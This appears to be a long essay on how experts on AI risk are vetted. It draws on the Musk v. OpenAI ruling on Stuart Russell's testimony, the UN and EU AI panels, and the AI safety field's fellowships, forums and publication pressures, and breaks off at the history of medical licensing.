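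Courts have applied the test unevenly. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the reporter of the committee that drafted the amendment, observes that "there is language in Daubert for everyone". Lenient judges cite the passage saying that cross-examination is the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence, and strict judges cite the passage that makes them gatekeepers. Many courts had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data, although the rule gave that job to the judge. The amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the rule and required judges to check that an opinion goes no further than its method supports.

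The committee considered a much stricter rule for forensic witnesses, such as those who match fingerprints. Before testifying, they would have had to show, with empirical tests, that their method was accurate and that they personally could apply it. The committee rejected this draft because it overlapped with Rule 702, because nobody could say exactly what "forensic" covered, and because other kinds of expert were questionable too. The last objection seems to me a better argument for extending the requirement than for dropping it. A federal judge can still admit an expert without seeing any score for that person's earlier judgements.

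### Four opinions from Stuart Russell

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, to testify before the jury. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude his testimony.

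At a hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Russell's opinions lacked an adequate scientific basis and were simply his personal views, but did not dispute his credentials, according to Local News Matters. When the judge said she would probably allow the testimony, one lawyer asked her at least to bar any claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The lawyer said Russell had put that risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years. Those rates imply a risk of 10% to 26% over the decade, far above what either group in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected by 2100.

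On 25 March, the judge found Russell qualified to give opinions on AI's transformative power, its risks and the incentives driving it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). She cited his position as a professor of computer science, his nearly fifty years of studying AI and his extensive publications on it, including on safety. She then went through the four opinions.

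| Russell's opinion, in brief | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | Directly related to Musk's theory of the case |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks | Admitted | Directly related to Musk's theory of the case |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | Admitted | Russell's experience, and evidence of massive private investment |
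| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | Reliance on other people's probabilities, and the danger of unfair prejudice |

The ruling on incentives shows that courts don't always keep a witness's qualifications separate from the reliability of an opinion. OpenAI complained that this opinion rested only on "Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. In response, the judge cited Russell's career, including policy work and co-founding an association for safe AI, and an earlier case in which forty years in an industry had been a sufficient basis. So the experience that qualified Russell also helped to make the opinion admissible. The opinion concerned what companies and governments want, a subject for economists and political scientists at least as much as for someone who has spent a career on algorithms. Ballantyne would ask which part of it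 Russell was competent to judge.

OpenAI objected that Russell's opinion on catastrophe cited probabilities of human extinction that he hadn't analysed and that came from "unsourced hearsay". Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt those probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's statement at the hearing that Russell had determined the risk. The judge wrote that an expert can't simply relay other people's hearsay. She added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. Her second reason comes from Rule 403, which lets judges exclude even relevant evidence that is too likely to sway a jury unfairly.

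### What the judge decided, and what she didn't

The American judge did not find that the case for AI catastrophe is unscientific, that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that Russell is unqualified to discuss one. She also did not consider whether another expert, with a worked-out estimate, could testify about extinction. She gave two reasons for excluding the opinion, the borrowed probabilities and the risk of frightening the jury, so the order doesn't show whether the first would have been enough on its own. As a ruling by one trial judge, it doesn't bind other courts.

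It is also unclear whether the judge would have admitted Russell's opinion without the figures. Russell summarised it without giving a probability, saying only that the risks "could become potentially catastrophic". The judge's wording about prejudice seems to allow a version without the figures, but she excluded the whole opinion.

Her treatment of another witness suggests that the problem was more the source of the numbers than their uncertainty. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. That range is wide, and nobody will ever observe the true figure. OpenAI attacked the method, but the district court admitted the estimate because Wazzan had adequately explained it, starting from Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before Musk left in 2018. The judge stressed that she didn't have to agree with the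 result. Local News Matters reported that she had also seemed reassured at the March hearing to learn that Wazzan had worked as a venture capitalist.

By that standard, a court would be more likely to accept an expert who built up an extinction estimate from stated assumptions, and was willing to defend it under questioning, than one who quoted a range of other people's figures. The first expert's estimate might be no more accurate, but opposing lawyers could at least attack its assumptions, whereas they couldn't cross-examine the people whose figures the second expert repeated.

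On 30 April, during the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again to have Russell testify about extinction and catastrophe. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Molo called the risks scientifically accepted and said many experts around the world believed in them. The judge replied, "I believe you may believe that." She barred the testimony, this time mainly because the subject was outside the case, which concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, but added that a federal court might hold one someday. According to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*, she also found it ironic that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks.

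Molo offered the judge the agreement of other experts, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. That evidence might have failed even in a trial about AI safety. Many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but the surveys show far too much disagreement about its likelihood for a lawyer to call any particular estimate generally accepted.

The professor who had studied extinction risk for decades had to avoid the subject, but the jurors heard about it anyway from Musk, who had a rival AI company and a great deal of money at stake. Explaining the decision to found OpenAI, Musk testified that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, but "could also kill everyone". He could say this because witnesses may describe their own motives without being experts.

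Russell testified on 4 May and was the only expert on the technology that Musk's side called. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he described cybersecurity threats, misaligned systems and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek, reports that he also listed discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, and said that whichever company reached AGI first would have a very big advantage. Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour for his testimony. Russell had not assessed OpenAI's safety policies, so he could explain why a company might cut corners but could not say whether OpenAI had done so.

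Nobody learned what the jury made of it, because the jurors never reached the merits. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, according to DW, but the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

### Forty people for the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. Its members advise but have no power to regulate.

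Governments were arguing about who should sit on the UN's scientific panel on AI before it existed. In one draft resolution from June 2025, the founding clause described the panel as "multidisciplinary" and gave it forty members. The draft of 24 June added "with balanced geographic representation" to that clause. Under the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the members also elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

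According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call ran for about five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the 40 places. The selectors looked for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", then for a mix of disciplines, a balance of regions and genders, and candidates from both developing and developed countries. They also gave "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality. Those selected were 19 women and 21 men.

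The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies screened the candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. The criteria are public, but they are too general for an outsider to tell why one professor of machine learning got a place and another didn't.

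The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a few lines on each person. Most are computer scientists. There is one philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, along with a scholar of children's rights online, a former physician and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Of the four groups that claim expertise in AI risk, machine-learning researchers are very well represented, ethicists are barely represented, and the biographies describe no forecasters or professional auditors. Only two biographies mention AI safety or alignment, but such short notes leave a lot out. Yoshua Bengio's mentions neither, although he is among the best-known people working on AI safety.

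At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who campaigns against disinformation and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio won the Turing Award. These are about the most famous prizes a journalist and a computer scientist can win, but neither was for judging the long-run risks of AI.

### The vote

The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About 70 of the 193 member states didn't vote. The Assembly had created the panel by consensus six months earlier, but the United States now asked for a recorded vote and objected strongly to the panel's existence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reports that the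 United States also criticised the selection as not transparent and refused to cede authority over AI. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote. According to the United Nations record, she recalled the bloc's demand for "the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping how the world governs AI. Her concern was who gets a say, whereas the American complaint about transparency is partly about whether the selectors picked the right people. That complaint deserves an answer even from those who think the United States had other motives for making it.

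In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes an earlier dispute over how much influence governments should have on nominations to the panel. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Developing countries wanted governments to have more influence, and richer countries strongly opposed any channel for it. Both positions are understandable, because a government that helps choose the experts is more likely to listen to them but may also choose people who will say what it wants to hear.

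Oweke compares the AI panel with the UN's bodies on climate change and biodiversity, where governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. Experts there keep control of the evidence, but a full round of climate reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel has to report every year, and governments don't approve its findings. It also started without rules of procedure, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead, so its members have to decide how to select evidence and review drafts.

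Panel members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but they can keep them. Four of the forty work mainly for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). Oweke doubts whether the panel can shield its work from industry influence in these circumstances. The argument for including company employees is that they know things outsiders don't.

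### The EU's panel and the International AI Safety Report

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI. Its experts can formally alert officials to a model that may pose serious risks across the EU. The law requires every member to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, so the four company employees on the UN's panel could not serve on the EU's.

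The law is much less exact about expertise than about independence. Members must have particular competence and scientific or technical expertise in AI, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The expertise requirement is nearly circular, so the European Commission, which picks the members, has to decide what counts as proof. It must also ensure fair representation of women and men and of different countries. Independence is easier to write into law because officials can check it by looking at contracts and shareholdings, as Goldman's layperson could.

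The International AI Safety Report relies more on the standing of one person, Bengio, whom the British government chose as its chair. The report came out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The researchers who wrote the report worked under Bengio and had the final say over its content. Such an arrangement can produce a coherent report quickly. It also involves trusting other experts because of trust in one, as Goldman's laypeople do, except that nobody has been able to verify the first expert's judgement about catastrophe.

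Yoshua Bengio now leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. If both reach the same conclusion about extreme risks, officials may treat the agreement as independent confirmation. They should first check how many contributors and sources the two share.

Committees of the US Congress have no equivalent of Rule 702 or the EU's independence test, and largely invite whom they like. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied more than 74,000 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees seek information from outsiders, and which outsiders they ask. The data cover every subject and end before ChatGPT, so they don't show who testifies about AI risk. But a witness's appearance before Congress partly reflects whom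 the committee's leaders wanted to hear.

### What each procedure accepts as proof

| | US federal court | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Each side offers witnesses and the judge admits or excludes them | UN bodies screen, the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Proof of expertise | Knowledge, skill, experience, training or education | "Outstanding expertise" in AI or a related field | Scientific or technical expertise in AI |
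| Ties to AI companies | Allowed, and open to cross-examination | Allowed if disclosed | Not allowed |
| Balance of countries and sexes | Not considered | Required | Required |

All three procedures rely on careers and credentials to establish expertise. The court's is the most demanding because only the court also examines the opinion, claim by claim, before anyone uses it. But this depends on an opponent who is paid to find the weak points. OpenAI's lawyers noticed that Russell's probabilities came from other people, while a panel that works by consensus may have nobody with the same motive to look for such problems.

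### Does balance compete with competence?

Critics of quotas would say that a panel with at most two Americans must be weaker than one made up of the best forty applicants, since so much of the most advanced AI comes from American companies. They are probably right on some subjects. For example, relatively few people can explain how laboratories train their newest models, and they work in a handful of places.

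The objection to selecting experts partly by nationality assumes that selectors can rank the applicants. They can do so roughly for technical knowledge, but not for judgement about catastrophe. Choosing a Ugandan professor over a third American one may therefore not reduce accuracy, and may even improve it.

A mixed panel can be more accurate than a panel of specialists if its members' errors are more independent. Suppose 40 specialists each estimate some quantity with a typical error of 1 unit, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because most of them trained in the same places. The typical error of their average is the square root of 0.5 + 0.5/40, or about 0.72. Now suppose the 40 members of a mixed panel each have a typical error of 1.5 units, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.1. The typical error of their average is 1.5 times the square root of 0.1 + 0.9/40, or about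 0.53, which is lower than the specialists' even though each member is less accurate. If the correlation in the mixed panel were 0.4, its error would be about 0.97, and the specialists would be much more accurate.

Choosing experts from different countries makes their errors more independent only if nationality affects which mistakes people make about AI, and there is little reason to assume it does. On the UN's panel, six members listed under countries other than the United States hold posts at American universities, including those for Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may bring experience that their American colleagues lack, but they also read many of the same papers and attend the same conferences. Selectors who wanted independent errors would do better to ask where people trained, who funds them and what they already believe about AI risk, but the UN's published criteria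 include none of these.

Representation has a second justification that doesn't depend on errors. The ethicists argue that how AI harms people depends on the institutions around it. Someone who has worked in Kampala or Manila may know things about the institutions there that nobody in California does. That knowledge is a form of competence, but a selector who counted machine-learning papers would miss it. And when the panel decides which risks deserve attention first, it is partly making a moral judgement that no group of specialists is entitled to make for everyone else.

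Neither justification helps much with a claim such as "AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100". A balanced panel can make such a number more acceptable to governments without making it more accurate. The members write their own working rules, so they could apply the test that Russell's opinion on catastrophe failed, and publish a probability only if someone on the panel adopts it and explains how they reached it.

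## How do newcomers earn recognition, and are credentials inflating?

The UN's selectors and the judge in Musk's case were assessing people with long careers, which graduates who want to work on AI risk don't have. Until recently, few university departments wanted students of the subject either, so people who work on AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, found their own ways of selecting newcomers.

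### Forums, grants and fellowships

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings gave rise to much of the field, has no university degree. He founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and published his warnings about self-improving AI online. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say those warnings and his Harry Potter fan fiction helped persuade them to join the field.

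Newcomers who publish on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, earn recognition from readers. *From Paperclips to Bombs* explains that moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and that readers then vote on posts, with votes from users who have built up a good score counting for more. The AI Alignment Forum, a stricter offshoot, admits only people who have earned the "significant trust" of existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough.

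An unknown student with a good argument can get noticed on a forum within days, which is an advantage over spending years on a doctorate. But weighted votes give people whose earlier views were popular extra influence over which views become popular, and that is almost enough to create the runaway echo chamber Nguyen describes.

Career advisers and funders help people turn a reputation on a forum into a job. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, advertises posts at AI companies, charities and government bodies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. A grant pays someone's rent for a year and shows the next funder that somebody thought this person worth backing.

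Fellowships combine training with introductions. MATS, one of the best known, matches fellows with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute for about three months, and roughly three-quarters of the fellows then continue for another six to twelve. Mentors compete for places too. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80 fellows. It wanted to choose the mentors using expert opinions from a range of perspectives within the field.

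Established researchers help choose the mentors, the mentors choose the fellows, and many of the fellows become established researchers. Outsiders can check the technical skill of the established researchers who help choose the mentors, but not their judgement about catastrophe.

Funding for AI safety now comes from more varied sources. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes entered a field that had depended on one donor. Investors also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. This should help dissenters, because a researcher rejected by a foundation can now apply to a ministry, but it will help them less if both rely on the same advisers to decide whom to fund.

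### How the field decides what it knows

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied how these institutions work together. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the community forms its beliefs and recruits its members, which Princeton CITP, the research centre where they worked, lists:

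- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A hypothetical student might read about extinction on a forum, find a forecast that makes it seem urgent, write an essay on a question posed by a funder, and win a prize that leads to a research job. At every stage, the people judging the student already think the danger is serious.

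Ahmed and colleagues relied mostly on qualitative evidence. They looked at what the community published, how it recruited, and the FTX Future Fund, which paid for a lot of this work until Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022. This is good evidence of how people and ideas move through the field, but weaker evidence that the field is unusual, because they did not examine another one in the same depth. Particle physicists also teach, fund and hire one another, although, as Nguyen noted, they can also point to nuclear engineers whose reactors work.

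A 2026 sociology paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, is more positive. It combines an analysis of safety experiments, a map of who publishes with whom, and a study of job advertisements. It finds that people with "hybrid credentials" connect universities with companies. It also argues that the field's ambiguities are productive because they let universities, companies, non-profits and governments work together and exchange money and prestige.

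Paul Christiano is an example of a hybrid. He worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People like this are very useful because they can help laboratories and officials understand each other. But a minister should be careful about treating each job as separate evidence of expertise. Later employers may have hired someone partly because earlier ones did, in which case three impressive employers are little more evidence than one.

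### Is the field too closed?

Critics say AI safety has become insular. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, said it is much easier to take on someone familiar than "a random person from the internet". Most employers would admit to the same preference, but it means a newcomer's chances depend partly on whom they have met.

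The intellectual drawback is that mistakes can survive. Researchers who study language software complain that newcomers to interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models, reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI with studies of ape language from fifty years ago, and warns that a small group of people who sincerely expect rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

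Some insiders agree. The 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity as one of the movement's biggest mistakes, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. One of them, Daniel Filan of METR, was uneasy about how close the movement is to the AI companies. Filan said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

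Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim, and found none. With so small a sample, the true share could be as high as 28%. Navaie was also the only person to code the papers, and the measure seems to me rather unfair, because a new paper usually appears before anyone else has had a chance to replicate it. A better check would look for replications a year or two later, and would do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations properly, which suggests that the community still questions itself.

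Defenders of the field reply that universities left it little choice. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies had little interest in funding the work, and universities couldn't afford to train the largest models. Publication was also slow. Even a fast conference takes about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares to three years in other fields.

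This is a convincing explanation of why people built their own institutions, but a less convincing reason to stay apart now. Eminent professors signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences, and hostility from academics wasn't among them. The researchers said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

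University recognition would bring in reviewers from outside the circle, who could catch a badly designed experiment or a supposedly new method that already exists. They would be no better placed than anyone else to judge an author's estimate of the chance of extinction, but a professorship might lead the public to think they had checked it.

### Twenty posts and a hundred applicants

As more people complete fellowships, employers may start to expect one. Two theories help to explain what would happen then.

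The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a credential can be useful to an employer even if its holder learned nothing while earning it. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. But if able people can earn a credential with less time, money or effort than others need, only able people will find it worth having, and employers can use it to identify them, which Spence called signalling.

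In *The Credential Society* (1979), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that American employers had raised their educational requirements mainly because more people had degrees and were competing for the same good jobs. In his view, most of the work had not become correspondingly harder, and people learned most of what they needed on the job.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 posts, and each values a post at £10,000. A certificate would cost the 20 most able applicants £4,000 each in fees and time, but everyone else £12,000 because they would need far longer to pass. Only those 20 take it, and the employer hires them and gets the best people, as Spence's theory predicts.

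Then a cheaper course opens. The certificate now costs the 20 ablest people £1,000, another 60 £2,000 and the remaining 20 £3,000. If 80 people hold it and the employer considers only them, each has a one-in-four chance of a post, worth £2,500 on average. That exceeds the cost for those 80 but not for the other 20, who now have no chance of a post.

The work is the same as before, but the applicants together spend £140,000 on certificates instead of £80,000. If the employer chooses among the 80 holders at random, only about five of the 20 ablest will get posts. The employer's obvious next step is to ask for a second certificate, and credentials inflate as a result.

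### Is this happening in AI safety?

Competition has increased. The table shows the size of each programme alongside application figures from an unsigned MATS analysis, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The last two sizes come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and the first is the number MATS expected to accept.

| MATS programme | Completed applications | Places | Applications per place |
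|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 80 | 11 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 18 |

The acceptance rate therefore fell from about 9% to just over 5% in a year and a half. Some of the fall may be seasonal, because the winter programmes attract fewer applications, but the rate also fell between the two summers. The rate for 2026 may be slightly lower still, because MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts only 108 people who accepted an offer.

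Transformer reports a much steeper rise in applications, roughly twentyfold in three years. Even if the count had reached 1,454 by the end of that period, it would have had to start at about 70. That is possible for a very young programme, but the rise would then reflect how small MATS used to be more than recent competition. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, so adding up applications from several years would exaggerate how many people want to enter the field.

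Credentials have inflated only if employers ask for more of them for the same work. The number of applicants for each place can rise without this happening, just as a popular restaurant can turn away more would-be cooks every year without ever asking for a diploma.

The degrees held by MATS applicants hint at credential inflation. Between the summer of 2024 and the winter programme of 2025–26, the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%, and the share whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The text beside these figures nevertheless describes applicants as becoming less formally credentialed, possibly because of the 2026 summer column, which shows only 8% with doctorates. That column adds up to just 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from it. In each of the four complete columns, only 2% had not been to college, so few people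 with Yudkowsky's schooling seem to apply, although MATS says it welcomes people whom traditional routes overlook.

A rise in doctorates among applicants could come from credential inflation or from the field's new respectability, which attracts people who already have doctorates and would once have stayed in physics. To tell which, we need to know what selectors reward.

There is some evidence against inflation. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counts how many kinds of previous involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programmes, each summer 2026 applicant listed. It then checks which applicants at least one mentor or research group later put on its list of people it wanted. A randomly chosen applicant who made a list would have a higher count than one who didn't about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. If earlier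 programmes had become a requirement, the difference should be larger, although a simple count could miss this if nearly everyone had already done one.

Applicants' opinions mattered more. MATS asked them to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely each ranking matched a reference list. Among the fifth of applicants whose rankings matched best, 15.1% made a mentor's list, compared with 3.8% of the fifth whose rankings matched worst. Agreement may not have caused their success, because people who know the subject well may both rank the risks conventionally and do better research. The analysis recommends keeping the question as a "cheap and effective screen". Using it that way would make a MATS fellowship partly a sign that the fellow agrees with the people who award it, which is the weakness Goldman warned about.

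### Do the selectors pick the right people?

Stricter selection would be easier to defend if it picked people who went on to do better work. In 2026 MATS had a language model reject applicants who clearly fell short, then used language models to score the rest. For its experimental research track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the score predicted well which applicants mentors would want, but much of that was because applicants with low scores seldom reached a mentor.

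Among 87 applicants who took a separate work test designed by Anthropic, the correlation between their scores and their test results was only 0.05. All 87 had already passed the earlier rounds, which makes any real relationship harder to see, and the margin of error runs from −0.17 to 0.26. The result still suggests that the score does little to distinguish between strong candidates.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three earlier programmes, information from the application accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. (The text says the figure was under 25% in all three, but two of these numbers are higher.) Each estimate comes from fewer than 70 fellows. The ratings also include "mission alignment", so they partly measure whether mentors approve of a fellow's aims.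 The analysis concludes that finely ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. The employer in the example has a similar problem when choosing among 80 certificate-holders.

Personal contact seems to have helped some applicants more than their scores did. Fourteen applicants failed the scored round but had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process. Eight of them made a mentor's list, mostly through that process. Nanda had seen these people work, which is better evidence than an application form. But an equally good applicant who had never met Nanda would not have had that second chance.

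MATS advertises that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety, but some of them would have found such jobs anyway. MATS could estimate the fellowship's effect by tracking applicants it narrowly rejected. If nearly as many of them were working in the field two years later, and doing equally good research, then employers who required the fellowship would be turning away good researchers for no benefit.

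There seem to be no published figures on how often advertisements for AI safety posts ask for a doctorate, a fellowship or publications, or on how this has changed. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* examines advertisements, but to understand how organisations present themselves and describe candidates. The field also has no agreed head count, partly because people disagree about who belongs to it.

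If requirements have risen, it may be because the work has become harder. Someone who tested a chatbot in 2022 could learn a lot by typing in questions and reading the answers. Testing an agent that works alone for hours on a computer network takes far more engineering, so an employer who now asks for more experience may need it. Researchers could distinguish this from credential inflation by comparing job advertisements for the same duties over several years, then checking whether people hired under the stricter requirements did the job better. The new AI audit certificates would be a good place to start, because hardly anyone held them a few years ago.

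The figures so far show fiercer competition for places, but they don't establish that credentials are inflating. The pressures that cause inflation certainly exist, since every fellowship awarded adds to the number of people who hold one.

### When anyone can produce a paper

Publication is an older way for newcomers to prove themselves, and AI is weakening it. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, explains that the impact of research often becomes visible only years later. Institutions that must award jobs and grants before then use publication as an intermediate signal of quality. In Spence's terms, the signal worked because writing a good paper was very hard for anyone who didn't understand the subject.

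Theoretical computer science, whose researchers prove theorems about what computers can and cannot do efficiently, shows most clearly what happens when a paper stops being good evidence of its author's ability. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that works done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for the field's major conferences, are becoming more frequent. The science may gain a great deal, since a correct proof is just as correct when a machine finds it, but readers can infer much less from the paper about the person named as its author.

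STOC, one of those major conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if they did nothing. They worried about having too many papers to discuss and too many mediocre ones, and about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. The STOC call for papers therefore introduced several experimental rules:

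- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, and every submission is public.
- Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.
- Authors must supply a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.

According to STOC, the public list for 2027 nevertheless contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. There might have been even more without the rules, but a five-paper limit does little to stop thousands of people from submitting one each.

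The video requirement is the most interesting because it is meant to restore some of the effort that AI has removed. One listed author has to appear on screen and present the work themselves, although AI may help with the slides. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* describe the talk as evidence of the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. But the other authors don't have to appear, reviewers don't have to watch, and the presenter could rehearse an explanation written by AI. Nobody asks the presenter questions, even though unanswered questions were one of the organisers' main worries. A ten-minute live conversation would be a much better test, but 1,665 of them would take about 280 hours.

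Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one that has no author qualified to review for the conference. Papers without a qualified author made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. ICLR's organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee.

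This rule is understandable, but it affects newcomers most. A self-taught researcher with two good papers must now hold one back or find an established co-author. ICLR admits that the rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell their names to papers they didn't work on. If that happened, a newcomer's publication would show that they knew the right person, and critics already say that recognition in AI safety depends on connections.

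Hiring committees have to adapt as well. They could read only a few of each candidate's papers and test how well the candidate understands them.

Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that limits on how many papers are considered are already common in Europe. Job applicants attach three papers they are proud of, and the committee reads them. British universities' national assessment and the main German and Dutch research funders follow the same principle. Huiberts argues that young researchers who want these jobs then care only about their best three papers. This removes the reward for producing dozens of papers with AI. It doesn't stop someone from submitting three excellent papers that AI wrote, so committees would have to rely mainly on testing whether applicants understand the papers they submit.

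Such a test suits mathematics very well. A committee can ask why a proof needs a particular step, and any competent member can tell whether the answer is right. A committee hiring in AI safety can do the same for the design of an experiment. If it asks what the experiment implies about catastrophe, it can find out whether the candidate has thought hard about the question, but its members can judge the answer only against their own opinions.

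## What happened when earlier professions certified people before testing their methods?

American states and professional boards licensed or certified doctors, clinical psychologists, forensic dentists and midwives before anyone had shown that those who qualified got better results than those who didn't. Like a committee hiring in AI safety, they could judge candidates mainly against their own opinions. In each field, researchers later found a way to check whether those who qualified did better.

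### Physicians

For most of the nineteenth century, anyone in the United States could call themselves a doctor and treat patients however they liked, the historian James Mohr told the University of Oregon when his book *Licensed to Practice* came out. Several schools of medicine competed for patients. The Regulars, whose leaders ran the American Medical Association, considered themselves the scientific school. Homeopaths gave extremely diluted remedies, and Eclectics relied heavily on plants.

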